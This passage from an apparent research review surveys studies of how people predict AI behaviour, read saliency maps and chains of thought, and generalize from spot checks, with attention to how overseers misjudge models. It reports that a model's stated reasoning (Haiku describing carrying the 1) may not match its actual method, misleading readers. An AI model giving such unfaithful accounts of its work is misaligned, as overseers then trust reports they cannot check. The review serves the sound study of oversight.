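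The test rules out people repeating their earlier number, but someone who remembers giving 30 out of 100 can easily double it. Everyone chose first and predicted second, so the experiment can't show how strong self-projection would be in people who had not just thought about their own choice. The order is probably not the whole explanation, because the gap also appeared with Ross and colleagues' stories, where students estimated first and chose afterwards.

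Measurement error makes the estimates of ρ too low. A hurried or careless choice is an imprecise measure of what someone prefers, which weakens the apparent link between their choice and their prediction. For six problems, He and colleagues corrected for this error by using each person's choices in related problems, and the estimates of ρ rose from 0.35–0.49 to 0.41–0.55.

Experience with AI made little clear difference. Participants used generative AI on about two days a week on average. ρ was about 0.06 lower among those who used it at least that often. This difference could be due to chance, although the data do not exclude a drop of up to 0.16. ρ was about 0.08 higher among people who had used a text chatbot such as ChatGPT than among people who had not, and no measure of experience was associated with more accurate predictions. Perhaps everyday uses, such as getting help with an email,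 do not teach people how a chatbot would split money with a stranger. The study did not include professional overseers as a group, and they see far more of a model's decisions.

ρ was about 0.06 lower when people took longer over a prediction, a small change from a typical value of about 0.4. This fits Epley and colleagues' finding that people rely more on their own view when hurried, but taking longer would not help an overseer much. Copying text from the page was associated with a larger improvement in accuracy. The 11% of participants whom the researchers caught doing this made errors about 15% smaller, possibly because some of them had asked a chatbot.

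In September 2025, He and colleagues repeated the experiment with 300 new people, who predicted the average choice of other participants instead of the chatbot's. The ratio of ρ for the chatbot to ρ for people ranged from 0.63 to 1.24 and averaged 0.87. On average, people gave their own choice nearly as much weight when predicting a chatbot as when predicting other humans, although a person's own choice is usually better evidence about humans.

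The group's average predictions for people were much more accurate than the predictions for GPT-4o. They also cast doubt on whether the first group had adjusted its predictions for an AI. In the simplest giving problem, the new participants gave 20.13 tokens on average and predicted that others would give 23.93, which is 3.80 too many. In the main experiment, predictions for GPT-4o had been 4.41 above what people gave. The two gaps were also roughly similar in the other giving problems. Participants may therefore have expected GPT-4o to be no more generous than they thought people were, in which case the relative accuracy of 0.20 overstates what they knew about it. The comparison is rough because different people took part, eight months apart.

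These findings do not show why people's own choices are linked to their predictions of an AI's choices. Kevin He told Penn Today, the University of Pennsylvania's news site, that people may be projecting onto AI as they do onto one another, and that the marketing and design of AI products may add to this tendency. The link could also come from beliefs about what is right. Someone who thinks an even split is right may therefore give half and expect a well-designed assistant to do the same.

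### When people expect AI to differ from them

*Verbalizing LLMs' assumptions to explain and control sycophancy* (2026) reports that people expect significantly different responses from an AI than from a human in conversation. Vijayakumar, Yang and DeFranza, in *Does Interacting with AI Make Us Think More Rationally?*, found that people strongly believe AI decides by logic and humans by feeling. Such beliefs ought to reduce anthropomorphic projection, but they do not necessarily improve people's predictions of what an AI will decide.

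In *Humans expect rationality and cooperation from LLM opponents in strategic games*, Barak and Costa-Gomes (2025) had 72 students play a game in groups of three, where each player tries to guess two thirds of the average guess. Two thirds of any average above zero is lower than that average, so players who follow the reasoning through keep lowering their guess until they reach 0. The students guessed 29 on average against other students and 23 against ChatGPT and Claude. Those who chose 0 against the models said they did so because the models could reason and, to the researchers' surprise, because the models tended to cooperate. Both models, which were early versions, had in fact guessed 50.

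These students wrongly expected the models to reason further than people do. In a larger version of the game, participants in a study by He and colleagues made nearly the opposite mistake. They predicted that GPT-4o would guess about 49, close to their own average of 51, but it guessed 24.

Self-projection might help explain the contrast. The lower guesses against AI came mainly from the students who were good at strategic reasoning, about a sixth of the group. They may have expected the models to reason as they did, while most of the online participants had not seen where that reasoning leads and so had no reason to expect a chatbot to follow it. But people must also see the logic of 0 to expect *anyone* to choose it, so the result doesn't show that the students were projecting their own reasoning onto the models. A belief that AI is logical helps even less in the giving problems, because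 logic alone does not determine how much to give a stranger.

People can also expect a model to act like a person and still judge it by a different standard. In *Do people expect different behavior from large language models*, Niszczota and Antoniou (2026) asked 2,658 people in Britain and the United States how socially appropriate they found decisions about dividing money. When the recipient had no say, people rated splits as less appropriate if a language model had made them for a user than if a person had, though the most common rating did not change. The study measured what people thought others would approve of, not what they predicted a model would do.

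r depends greatly on which model is being predicted. He and colleagues gave the same problems to three other models of the time. In the simplest giving problem, GPT-4o gave 49 tokens, GPT-4o-mini gave 31, Gemini 1.5 Pro gave 89 and Gemini 1.5 Flash gave none. The participants' average prediction of 31.68 was almost perfect for GPT-4o-mini, with a relative accuracy of 0.94. This was because GPT-4o-mini chose much as people do, not because participants understood it better, since the predictions were the same ones compared with GPT-4o. Participants did not know which model they were predicting, so even an expert could have missed GPT-4o's answer by a wide margin, and a low r in this experiment partly reflects that unavoidable ignorance.

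The estimate of ρ does not have this weakness, because it does not depend on what the model chose. For that reason, He and colleagues expect self-projection to continue with models newer than those they tested, while newer models may come closer to what people expect on average. This is plausible, but there seems to be no direct replication on a model from 2026. Current models often reason at length before they choose, and people who know this might expect a choice less like their own first reaction. They might also imagine the model weighing the same considerations they would.

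### Handing over the decision

He and colleagues also worked out, in theory, how much worse off projection would leave people who can delegate decisions to an AI. In one example, a person is asked to give to a charity. She knows how effective charities are in general but would need effort to learn about this one. She can do the research, give her usual amount without it, or let the AI decide. In the theory, the AI accounts for the charity's details but does not adapt to her tastes.

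Suppose that without research, a donor's gift would typically be $10 away from what she would choose if she knew the details. One AI always gives $21 too much. If she accounts for only half of that error (r = 0.5), she expects the AI to be $10.50 off, so she doesn't use it. A better-aligned AI gives $19 too much. She expects it to be $9.50 off and lets it decide, unless research takes little time or money. Her gift is now $19 off instead of $10, so the improved model has left her worse off. A donor with correct beliefs would use neither AI, so the better one's release wouldn't hurt her. With r at 0.2, as in the simplest giving problem, a donor could be willing to delegate to an AI that was almost $50 off.

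Self-projection also leads to too much delegation in a different way. Suppose an AI gives exactly what the average donor would want, so it makes mistakes only for people with unusual tastes, and donors who decide for themselves are typically $10 off. A donor who wants to give $15 more than average, and who self-projects with ρ = 0.35, expects the AI to miss her preferred amount by 0.65 × 15, or $9.75. Unless research takes little effort, she delegates and is $15 off. A donor who wants to give $16 more than average expects a miss of $10.40, so she decides for herself and is typically $10 off. People with moderately unusual preferences are therefore most at risk, because those with more unusual preferences can see, even after projecting, that the AI would not suit them.

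An overseer deciding whether to read a coding agent's changes before approving them is in a similar position. Reading takes attention, and skipping it seems safe if the agent probably did what the overseer would have done. On this theory, an overseer whose standards differ somewhat from the usual ones would approve too much work unread, and a modest improvement in the agent could make this worse.

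Nobody in He and colleagues' experiment delegated anything, so these costs are predictions. *Belief Updating and Delegation in Multi-Task Human-AI Interaction* (2026) gives some support for the step from belief to delegation. In that experiment, people who were more confident that an AI would be correct were substantially more likely to hand decisions to it. Participants also revised their beliefs only about half as much as Bayes's rule prescribes, so a mistaken expectation could last a long time. However, the experiment measured confidence in the AI's accuracy, not whether participants expected it to choose as they would.

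The theory also assumes an AI that treats every user alike, as GPT-4o did in the experiment. But an agent that knows its user's preferences should choose somewhat as the user would. *Strategic Tradeoffs Between Humans and AI in Multi-Agent Bargaining* (2025) concludes that even written instructions may pass some of the user's characteristics to the agent, based on an experimental marketplace in which people wrote the prompts for agents that negotiated for them. Some self-projection onto such agents would be accurate.

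People find it hard to tell how well an agent represents them. In *Should I State or Should I Show?*, Ellis and Huang (2026) compared having people describe their preferences to an AI in a prompt with showing it choices they had made. With as few as two choices, the AI predicted a person's decisions as well as it did with a prompt. Participants misjudged how the two approaches compared and often chose the less accurate one. The experiment did not test for projection.

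In *Co-design of LLM-based preference agents*, Fell (2026) helped 12 people build agents to represent them in household energy decisions. Most came to think their agent represented them well, and some felt it expressed their preferences better than they could. When the people and their agents separately answered the same new questions, the agents matched their owners only some of the time, and the agents' answers were more alike and more decisive than the people's. The study was small and did not test projection. Fell chose energy partly because few people have settled views on it, which makes it hard to tell whether an agent is reporting a preference or helping to form one. Someone who adopts the agent's answer as their own will then find that the agent agrees with them.

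## How people read an explanation by comparing it with their own

Participants in He and colleagues' experiment had no explanation to read, but overseers usually have one. According to Yang and colleagues, people interpret an AI's explanation by comparing it with the one they would have given. The researchers turned this idea into a formula and tested it with saliency maps, which mark the parts of an image that most influenced the AI's output.

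### The theory step by step

If a reader has to guess whether an AI labelled a picture "toaster" or "quill", they first form an expectation from the picture alone. They then compare the AI's saliency map with the maps they would draw themselves to justify each label. If the AI's map looks more like their map for "quill", they shift toward "quill".

Bayes's rule combines these pieces. For a picture *x*, a saliency map *e* and a label *c*:

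*P*(*c* | *e*, *x*) = *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) × *P*(*c* | *x*) / Σ [*p*(*e* | *c′*, *x*) × *P*(*c′* | *x*)]

The left side is the reader's belief, after seeing the map, that the AI chose label *c*. The prior, *P*(*c* | *x*), is their belief before seeing it. The likelihood, *p*(*e* | *c*, *x*), measures how readily the reader would give this map as an explanation for that label. The sum runs over all the available labels, so that the beliefs add up to 1.

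In this theory, readers put themselves in the AI's place twice. For the prior, they expect the AI to choose the label they would choose. For the likelihood, they judge how readily they themselves would produce this map, although they need to know how readily the AI would produce it.

The likelihood depends on how similar the AI's map is to the reader's own map for the same label:

*p*(*e* | *c*, *x*) = λ × exp[−λ × (1 − similarity)]

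The number λ sets how quickly the likelihood falls as the maps become less alike. For similarity, Yang and colleagues use a standard measure called cosine similarity. If *eᵢ* is the brightness of pixel *i* in the AI's map and *mᵢ* is its brightness in the reader's map, then

similarity = Σ *eᵢmᵢ* / (√Σ*eᵢ*² × √Σ*mᵢ*²)

The similarity between two maps is 1 when they have the same pattern of brightness and 0 when they have no bright pixels in common. In a simplified example, the picture has four equal regions that show a toaster, a quill, a table and a wall. The AI's map gives them brightnesses of 0.3, 1, 1 and 0. The reader would mark only the toaster to justify "toaster", and only the quill to justify "quill". The AI's map has a similarity of about 0.2 to the reader's toaster map and about 0.7 to their quill map.

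Suppose the reader began 80% sure that the AI had answered "toaster", and λ is 5. The λ in front of the exponential is the same for both labels and cancels out, which leaves

"toaster": 0.8 × exp(−5 × 0.8) ≈ 0.0147

"quill": 0.2 × exp(−5 × 0.3) ≈ 0.0446

The reader's belief in "toaster" falls from 0.8 to 0.0147 / (0.0147 + 0.0446), or about 0.25. The result depends heavily on λ. The belief would fall only to 0.71 with λ at 1, but to 0.03 with λ at 10. Yang and colleagues chose the λ that best fitted their participants' answers but do not report its value.

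With two labels, only the difference between the two similarities matters. A map that looks nothing like either of the reader's own maps leaves their belief at 0.8, as if they had seen no map. So a reader who follows this theory never concludes that the AI works in a way they had not thought of.

### Where the exponential comes from

The psychologist Roger Shepard proposed the exponential rule in 1987 as a universal law of generalization. In similarity generalization, animals and people extend what they know of one case to another, more strongly the more alike the two seem. For example, a bird that has eaten one kind of worm has to judge whether a slightly different kind is also good to eat. Shepard argued that the strength of generalization falls exponentially with distance in a "psychological space", where things that seem alike lie close together. He showed that the rule fitted data on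 shapes, speech sounds, Morse code signals and colours, the last in pigeons as well as people.

The earlier tests used small sets of simple stimuli. In *The Universal Law of Generalization Holds for Naturalistic Stimuli* (2023), Marjieh, Jacoby and colleagues tested the law on photographs of animals, fruits and vegetables. They asked 2,406 people questions such as how likely one animal was to have a certain enzyme if another animal had it. An exponential curve fitted the answers better than a straight line did, but hardly better than a quadratic curve. The exponential accounted for about half of the variation in the answers about animals and only a fifth in those about vegetables. *Ad hoc conceptual pacts generalize to undiscussed objects* (2025) studied how people extend agreed names for abstract figures to new figures, and found that a quadratic curve fitted better than the exponential.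 There is strong evidence that generalization drops steeply at first and then levels off, but weaker evidence that the curve is exactly exponential.

Shepard's law concerns whether a property of one thing extends to another. Yang and colleagues apply it to whether a reader would have given a certain explanation. This is a different kind of judgment, so applying the law to it needed a separate test.

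### What the experiment found

Yang and colleagues used 89 images and ResNet-50, a widely used image classifier. They included many images that the AI got wrong, so it had labelled only 30 correctly. Participants saw two labels for each image and tried to pick the one the AI had chosen. One label was always correct. The other was the AI's wrong answer or, if the AI had labelled the image correctly, a label it often confused with the correct one.

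The analysis included 41 people who saw only the images and 46 who also saw saliency maps, which the researchers made with a method called Bayesian Teaching. Two other groups, of 65 and 72 people, drew their own maps, one group for the true labels and the other for the alternatives. The researchers took the theory's prior from the answers of people who saw no maps, and its likelihood from the drawings. They then compared the theory's predictions with the answers of people who saw the AI's maps.

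Without maps, participants picked the true label 73% of the time. Their prediction match, or how often a person correctly predicts a model's output, was therefore high when the AI was correct and low when it was not.

| Prediction match | AI wrong (59 images) | AI right (30 images) |
|---|---|---|
| Without a saliency map | 33% | 86% |
| With a saliency map | 47% | 83% |

The maps raised prediction match by 14 percentage points when the AI was wrong, but participants still did slightly worse than a coin toss. When the AI was right, the maps lowered prediction match by about 3 points, a drop small enough to be due to chance. The effect varied widely across images, and the maps made predictions worse on 33 of the 89.

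The maps' overall benefit depends on how often the AI fails. Most classifiers in use are wrong on far fewer than two thirds of images. If this one had been wrong on one image in 10, and both changes had stayed the same size, the maps would have lowered prediction match by about 1 point overall (0.1 × 14 − 0.9 × 3 = −1.3).

Across the 89 images, the theory's estimates of prediction match had a correlation of .86 with the actual values. But much of that agreement may come from the prior, which is based on real people's answers about the same images. A model that used only the prior and ignored the maps would also have done fairly well.

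The published figures give a rough estimate of how much the comparison of maps improves predictions. The prior-only model's error on each image is the difference between the answers of people with and without maps. These differences averaged 8 points with a standard deviation of 17, so the mean squared error was about 0.08² + 0.17² ≈ 0.035. The full theory, which includes the comparison, reduced this error by 0.014, or about two fifths. Some of the remaining error must be noise, since the two groups contained different people. The reduction was statistically clear, so similarity to human-drawn maps helps predict how people respond to an AI's map.

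Yang and colleagues also replaced parts of the theory to see whether each one mattered. Measuring similarity by pixel-by-pixel differences made the predictions slightly worse, and so did replacing the exponential with a curve that does not steadily decline. The second result shows that people respond more to maps that are more like the human-drawn ones, but not that the response follows Shepard's exponential, because the researchers did not try other declining curves.

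### Is the AI like me, or just accurate?

Participants usually expected the AI to choose the true label, which is weak evidence of projection. The images were easy for people, so someone who thinks the AI will see what they see and someone who thinks the AI is probably right will choose the same label. Yang and colleagues call the result consistent with projection, and they summarize the hypothesis as participants expecting the AI to be mostly correct.

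People's mistakes cannot distinguish the two explanations either. Someone who mistakes a toaster for a radio will expect an AI to answer "radio" whether they think it resembles them or think it is accurate. The experiment by He and colleagues avoided this problem by asking questions with no right answer, so it is better evidence of self-projection.

The maps have a similar problem. Yang and colleagues told people drawing for the true label to enclose the object, such as the toaster, and told the other group to enclose "the critical regions you believe the robot attended to". Neither group had to mark what they themselves would have relied on. A participant could therefore behave as the theory predicts just by checking whether the bright area covers the toaster or the quill, without assuming that the AI thinks as they do.

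The researchers also removed drawings that differed too much from the consensus, which excluded 95 of the 160 people who drew maps for the true labels, and then averaged the rest. In a pilot study, they had found that people who pay attention tend to mark the same regions, so the rule probably removed a lot of careless work. But it would also remove anyone who had a good but unusual way of recognizing a toaster. Averaging then hides any remaining differences between people, and those differences would reveal self-projection. At most, the experiment supports anthropomorphic projection, because it compares the AI's maps only with what people in general would mark.

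A stronger version of the study would have each participant label the image and draw their own map before interpreting the AI's. If two people drew different maps for "toaster" and each was more persuaded by AI maps that resembled their own, a shared idea of where the toaster is could not explain the result.

### Reading behaviour in terms of purposes

Jacovi and colleagues propose instead that readers fit an explanation into the everyday concepts people use to make sense of one another. If a man robs a bank because he needs money to treat an illness, his need is part of his internal representation, their term for how he sees his situation. The illness caused that representation. If a faulty alarm let him get away, it affected the outcome but not his reasons. People also understand each cause by contrasting it with a case where it was different, such as one where the man was healthy.

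An AI's explanation usually covers only some of this. Suppose a model rates the review "Best Mexican I've ever had!" as positive and highlights the word "Mexican". The highlight shows that the word affected the rating, but not how the model interpreted it. If the model read it as a nationality, the relevant contrast might be "Best Indian I've ever had!" If it read it as a type of food, the contrast might be "Best fish I've ever had!" Two readers can agree that the word mattered and still expect different behaviour from the model on the next review.

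Jacovi and colleagues also describe projection, since they say readers fill such gaps with what they would have had in mind themselves. But they give it a smaller role than Yang and colleagues, who hold that readers judge the whole explanation by its likeness to their own. In Jacovi and colleagues' account, readers can take in what the explanation states and project only into what it omits. A more complete explanation should therefore reduce projection, whereas on Yang and colleagues' theory it could still mislead readers if it resembled the one they would have given for a different output. Neither team tested this, and Jacovi and colleagues ran no experiment.

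*People Attribute Purpose to Autonomous Vehicles When Explaining Their Behavior* (Gyevnar, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) provides some evidence that people think about machines in terms of purposes. The researchers showed 54 people short overhead animations of traffic and asked them to explain what a blue car did. Even when people were asked only to describe the car's actions, 38% of the answers contained phrases that express purpose, such as "in order to" or "wait to". Another 382 people then rated the explanations. The more an explanation seemed to mention the car's goals or intentions, the better and more trustworthy they found it, and this predicted their ratings better than anything else the researchers measured.

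Half of the writers read that the blue car was self-driving, and half read only that it was a car. The description made no difference to how good readers found the explanations or how much purpose they saw in them. People seem to use the same concepts for human drivers and self-driving cars. However, the rating questions always called the car self-driving, so the study did not test whether readers judge an explanation differently when they believe it is about a human.

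The result also doesn't show projection in either sense. A reader can understand that a car stopped to let pedestrians cross without imagining themselves driving. The study measured satisfaction, so an explanation that people liked because it mentioned goals may not have helped them predict what the car would do next.

### Learning from the AI's own record

People can also judge an AI by what it has done before. In *CoAX*, Bin Rawshan, Wang and Lim (2026) asked 20 students to think aloud while they predicted an AI's decisions from small tables of data, such as the acidity and alcohol content of a wine. After each prediction, they saw the AI's actual answer. Many looked for earlier cases with similar values. One student predicted the second of two labels because the alcohol and sulphates were high, as in a previous example. Others added up the explanation's scores for and against each label.

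Bin Rawshan and colleagues built these strategies into a model called CoAX and compared it with the answers of 335 online participants. The strategies fitted individual participants' answers more closely than general-purpose prediction programs did, at least before a penalty for the model's complexity. CoAX uses the same exponential rule as Yang and colleagues' theory, but it measures how similar a new case is to the AI's past cases and does not use the reader's own explanation.

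The two models of how people read explanations probably apply to different situations. The researchers chose wine, forest and income data partly so that participants would have few opinions of their own, and they gave them ten practice cases with feedback. Someone who knows little about wine has little to project, but can learn how this AI rates it. Yang and colleagues' participants already knew the objects involved, such as a toaster. An overseer who knows the subject but is new to the AI is closer to this second group, and may move toward the first as they see more of the AI's work.

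People sometimes kept to what they already thought despite seeing an explanation. When the explanation showed how important each feature was but not which label the feature supported, a strategy that ignored the explanation was the best fit for 22% to 35% of test sessions. In the think-aloud study, one student stopped using the importance scores because predictions based on them had sometimes been wrong.

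### What would carry over to written reasoning

Yang and colleagues say their framework could extend to text but would need new tests. The easiest extension is to highlighted words, which work much like a saliency map. Researchers already collect human "rationales", the passages that people mark as reasons for a label, such as "great movie" in a positive review. *A Systematic Comparison between Extractive Self-Explanations and Human Rationales in Text Classification* (Brandl, 2024) compared such passages with the ones that four language models picked out to explain their own decisions. Agreement between the two depended heavily on text length and task difficulty. Researchers could measure the similarity term in Yang and colleagues' formula on text in much the same way.

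Researchers often use this similarity to score how convincing an explanation is. *Exploring the Trade-off Between Model Performance and Explanation Plausibility of Text Classifiers* (2024) describes measuring plausibility by how well an explanation agrees with human rationales. This practice assumes something close to what Yang and colleagues set out to test. *Do Human Rationales Improve Machine Explanations?* (2019) gives that assumption some support. People judged that a model's explanations better supported its decisions when the model had been trained on human rationales. But human rationales also tend to pick out relevant passages, and readers could prefer explanations that do so without comparing them to their own.

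Readers also misjudge highlighted text for reasons other than projection. *Human Interpretation of Saliency-based Explanation Over Text* (2022) reports that word length, sentence length and the number of highlighted texts people had already seen affected how important they thought a word was to the model. A test of projection on text would have to rule out such effects.

The theory is harder to apply to a chain of thought, because similar wording is an unreliable sign that two texts describe the same method. A chain of thought also usually ends by stating the answer, so the reader has to infer how the model reached it and what the model will do next, rather than which label it chose.

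One can still adapt the formula by replacing the possible labels with possible methods. For example, Haiku claimed that it carried the 1 when adding 36 and 59. A reader might already be 90% sure that Haiku uses this school method. Haiku's account might have a similarity of 0.95 to what the reader would write after carrying the 1, and 0.2 to what they would write after using another method. With λ at 5, the reader's confidence that Haiku used the school method would rise above 99%.

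That increase comes entirely from readers asking what they would have written themselves. Haiku learned its explanation separately from its method, so it would probably describe carrying the 1 whichever method it used. A reader who knew this would give the text about the same likelihood under both methods and stay at 90%. Readers who judge a model's explanation by what they would have written can therefore become more confident in a false belief, even if they apply Bayes's rule correctly.

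The wording of an explanation may encourage readers to compare it with their own thinking. Lack, Tikhomirov and colleagues (2026), in *When Reasoning looks like Hidden Understanding*, argue that chains of thought invite comparison with human thinking through phrases such as "upon reconsidering the evidence, I revise that assumption", but they offer no experiment of their own. Jacovi and colleagues cite a 2021 study in which both computer-science students and people without AI training attributed human-like thought to an AI because of its explanations, and did so more strongly when the explanations were in ordinary language. Lack and colleagues add that readers defer to an AI only if they also think it knows better than they do. A reader who thinks so might take an unfamiliar step as a sign of expertise, a possibility that Yang and colleagues' theory does not allow for.

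The closest experiment on written explanations is in *Do LLM Self-Explanations Help Users Predict Model Behavior?* (Hong and Roth, 2026). It measured counterfactual simulatability, which is how well an explanation lets a reader predict the model's answers to related questions. The 28 participants saw a yes-or-no question with GPT-4's answer and predicted how GPT-4 would answer a follow-up question, then predicted again after reading its explanation of the first answer. Accuracy rose only from 61.4% to 63.4%, while average confidence rose from 3.21 to 4.38 on a five-point scale. Some of the extra confidence may have come from seeing the question a second time.

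Participants also wrote how they reached each prediction. Before reading the explanation, they often assumed that GPT-4 would give the same answer again. After reading it, many looked for a rule in the explanation and applied it to the follow-up question. This worked when GPT-4's answer followed the same rule, but at other times a persuasive detail led people to abandon a correct prediction. For example, one participant reasoned that GPT-4 would answer that police work is dangerous because its explanation had compared mail carriers with people in more dangerous jobs.

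These reasons fit Jacovi and colleagues' account better than Yang and colleagues', since participants seem to have absorbed what the text stated and extended it. But people may compare an explanation with their own without noticing or mentioning it. Hong and Roth did not ask participants how they themselves would have answered or explained the questions, so the results cannot show whether anyone projected.

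In a direct test, participants would solve a problem and write out their steps, then all read the same chain of thought from the model and predict how it would do on related problems. They would need to write their own steps first because seeing the model's could change how they solve the problem. Glasgow, Kopecky and colleagues (2022), in *Won't you see my neighbor?*, found signs that showing people which images a classifier treated as similar changed how they classified an image themselves. If participants project themselves onto the model, someone who rounds 59 up to 60 should be less convinced by Haiku's account than someone who carries the 1. No published study appears to have run this test.

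## How people generalize from one success or mistake

An overseer usually has time to check only a few of a model's answers and must use those to predict how it will do on the rest. When people judge one another this way, they consider how hard the task was. A student who solves a hard problem can probably solve easier ones, and a student who fails an easy problem will probably fail harder ones.

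### Why a spot check works for people

In a hypothetical example, an examiner thinks a new student is equally likely to be strong or weak at mathematics. Strong students solve 99% of easy problems and 60% of hard ones, while weak students solve 80% and 10%. The examiner sees one answer and applies Bayes's rule:

| Result | Chance if strong | Chance if weak | Examiner's new belief that the student is strong |
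|---|---|---|---|
| Solves a hard problem | 60% | 10% | 86% |
| Solves an easy problem | 99% | 80% | 55% |
| Fails a hard problem | 40% | 90% | 31% |
| Fails an easy problem | 1% | 20% | 5% |

Success on a hard problem and failure on an easy one change an examiner's opinion of a student most, because weak students rarely solve hard problems and strong students rarely fail easy ones. Dreyfuss and Raux (2025), in *Human Learning about AI*, call this the Ability Model. They based it on the statistics behind standardized tests, which place students on one scale of ability and problems on one scale of difficulty. They measure a task's difficulty for humans by the share of people who fail it.

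*Potemkin Understanding in Large Language Models* (Mancoridis, Vafa and colleagues, 2025) gives a related reason why short exams work for people. People misunderstand a concept in only a few of the countless possible ways. Someone who thinks a haiku has lines of 5, 8 and 5 syllables will get every haiku wrong in the same way, so a few well-chosen questions will expose the mistake. The same questions are a valid test of a model only if its misunderstandings resemble people's. The seven models in the study, which are now old, correctly defined concepts from literature, game theory and psychology 94.2% of the time. After defining a concept correctly, they still failed about 40% of the time when they had to produce an example. GPT-4o, for instance, explained an ABAB rhyme scheme correctly and then wrote lines that did not rhyme.

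Suppose the examiner now tests a model. Strong models solve 90% of problems and weak ones 60%, regardless of how hard people find them. On any problem, one success should raise the examiner's belief that the model is strong from 50% to 60%, and one failure should lower it to 20%. An examiner who still uses the figures for students will raise it to 86% after a success on a hard problem and lower it to 5% after a failure on an easy one.

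### Expecting a model to struggle where people do

Dreyfuss and Raux tested whether people make this mistake. They took 414 multiple-choice problems from an international school mathematics test and gave them to adults online to measure how hard each one was for people. The August 2023 version of ChatGPT solved 82% of the problems. It failed about a fifth of them at every level of human difficulty, a pattern none of the human test-takers showed.

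One group of 222 people then predicted how a randomly chosen person would do on ten of the problems, and 911 others predicted how ChatGPT would do. For every 10-percentage-point increase in the share of people who fail a problem, predicted success fell by about 6.5 points for people and 3.2 points for ChatGPT (slopes of −0.65 and −0.32). The correct slope was −1 for people, by definition, and about zero for ChatGPT. Participants expected ChatGPT to solve about 90% of the easiest problems and 65% of the hardest, overestimating its performance on easy problems and underestimating it on hard ones.

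In the researchers' theory, people judge how hard a task is for an AI by mixing two quantities:

perceived difficulty = λ × human difficulty + (1 − λ) × actual difficulty for the AI

The degree of projection, λ, lies between 0 and 1. The shallower slope for ChatGPT does not by itself show that λ was only about a half, because people also thought ChatGPT was better at mathematics than people are. Someone who expects nearly every answer to be right will predict similar accuracy on easy and hard problems. When Dreyfuss and Raux looked only at the tenth of forecasters who were most optimistic about people, the slope was −0.35, almost the same as for ChatGPT.

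In another part of the experiment, about 800 people predicted ChatGPT's chance of solving a hard problem, saw whether it had solved a different one, and predicted again. The researchers estimated that seeing it solve a problem that 87% of people fail raised expectations about 13 points more than seeing it solve one that 7% fail. Seeing it fail an easy problem lowered expectations only about 5 points more than seeing it fail a hard one, by the same estimates. Successes on hard problems therefore seem to have misled people more than failures on easy ones.

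These results concern what people in general find hard, so they are evidence of anthropomorphic projection. He and colleagues, by contrast, measured how people project their own preferences. Participants here solved each problem before making a prediction, and some may have relied on how hard they found it themselves. The main results do not separate this from the problem's average difficulty for people.

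Dreyfuss and Raux decline to call this projection an error. Most users know little about how an AI works, so human performance is a natural starting point for predicting its performance. Someone who ignored human difficulty and learned the AI's record one task at a time might become more accurate, but it would take longer. How well projection works depends on whether the AI succeeds less often on problems that people find harder, which was not the case in this set of problems.

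### Sixty rounds of practice

In a second experiment, Dreyfuss and Raux gave people a chance to correct a poor starting point through experience. Participants assigned 60 problems, one at a time, to either a human or an AI, and learned after each whether their pick had succeeded. Humans solved 78% of the easy problems and 23% of the hard ones. The AI solved 66% of both, so the best policy was to give easy problems to humans and hard ones to the AI.

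In the theory, someone who fully projects human difficulty onto an AI ends up using it for everything or for nothing. If the AI beats humans on hard problems, they will conclude that it has more ability and so must beat humans on easy ones too.

The researchers varied how human the AI seemed. Some participants worked with "Morgan", which had a name, a human-like logo and answers that appeared as if someone were typing them. Others worked with a "black box", described in the instructions without reference to a person. After the 60 rounds, everyone chose who would handle a final batch of each kind of problem. In the Morgan group, 34% of the 59 participants over-adopted by giving the AI both kinds, compared with 15% of the 58 in the black-box group. Only one policy was best, and 55% of the Morgan group chose it, compared with 73% of the black-box group.

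These groups were small. In an earlier sample of 309 people, over-adoption also fell, but participants did not make the best choice more often. The researchers suspected participants had misjudged which problems people found hard, so they labelled the problems "grade school" and "high school" for the later sample. The black-box presentation also lowered people's expectations of the AI from the start, but this did not fully explain the result. By the end, participants in the black-box group no longer assumed that an AI that did well on one kind of problem would do well on the other, which suggests they were projecting less.

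Over-adoption did fairly little harm in this experiment, much less than refusing the AI altogether would have. On 10 problems of each kind, the best policy would yield 14.4 correct answers on average, using the AI for everything would yield 13.2, and using only humans would yield 10.1.

### Mistakes no reasonable person would make

People may also judge a mistake by how human it looks. Dreyfuss and Raux studied this with Dewey, a chatbot on the parenting website ParentData.org that matches each question to a stored, human-vetted answer. When Dewey fails, it typically gives a good answer to the wrong question. A parent who asks which car seat to buy might get advice on where to install one, or a discussion of baby food brands. Both answers are unhelpful, but a person could more easily have made the first mistake.

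The researchers found five pairs of real conversations in which parents rated both answers equally useless but one misunderstanding much more reasonable than the other. They then showed 905 current or expecting parents three useful answers followed by two useless ones. Half saw the more reasonable mistakes and half saw the less reasonable ones. Expectations of the chatbot Dewey's accuracy fell 80% more after the less reasonable mistakes, and trust fell 75% more. Given a choice between a link to Dewey and a link to parenting articles, 39% of parents who saw the less reasonable mistakes chose Dewey, compared with 49% of those who saw the more reasonable ones. Only 1.3% (about 6 people) and 3.3% (about 15), respectively, used it in the next three weeks.

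Dewey was highly accurate overall, so the parents who gave up on it probably lost a useful source of advice. An answer about baby food is easier to recognize as a mistake than an answer about the wrong aspect of car seats. Answering a car seat question with advice about baby food would suggest deep confusion or inattention in a person, but Dewey did it because it chose the wrong entry using a matching score.

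A later experiment found much weaker evidence that people punish odd mistakes. Anthis, Cha and colleagues (2026), in *Effects of Generative AI Errors on User Reliance Across Task Difficulty*, showed 577 Americans ten attempts by an AI tool to draw diagrams. The tool got one, three or five wrong, and these were either the simplest diagrams or the most complex. Participants then bid for the chance to use the tool on new diagrams, with a reward of 50 cents for each success. Average bids fell from 27 cents after one mistake to 21 cents after five. They were 23 cents when the tool had failed on the simplest diagrams and 25 cents when it had failed on the most complex, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

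Mistakes on easy diagrams did lower people's broader expectations of AI slightly more than mistakes on hard ones. They also clearly reduced bids among people who rarely read or watch anything about AI, at least when the tool had made five mistakes, although the researchers had not planned that comparison. Anthis and colleagues suggest that people can accept unfamiliar strengths and weaknesses if they can see the pattern, as they do with calculators. The pattern here was easy to see because the mistakes were all at one end of the difficulty range. The new diagrams also ranged from easy to hard, so someone who had learned that the tool failed on simple ones could bid less for those and more for complex ones, and their average bid might not change.

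### Why a better model can do worse in use

People consider more than difficulty when they generalize. In *Do Large Language Models Perform the Way People Expect?*, Vafa, Rambachan and Mullainathan (2024) studied the whole process, which they call the human generalization function. Its inputs are a question, a model's response to it and a second question, and its output is a person's belief that the model will answer the second question correctly. Shepard's law describes how such generalization weakens as things become less alike, but the researchers learned the pattern from data.

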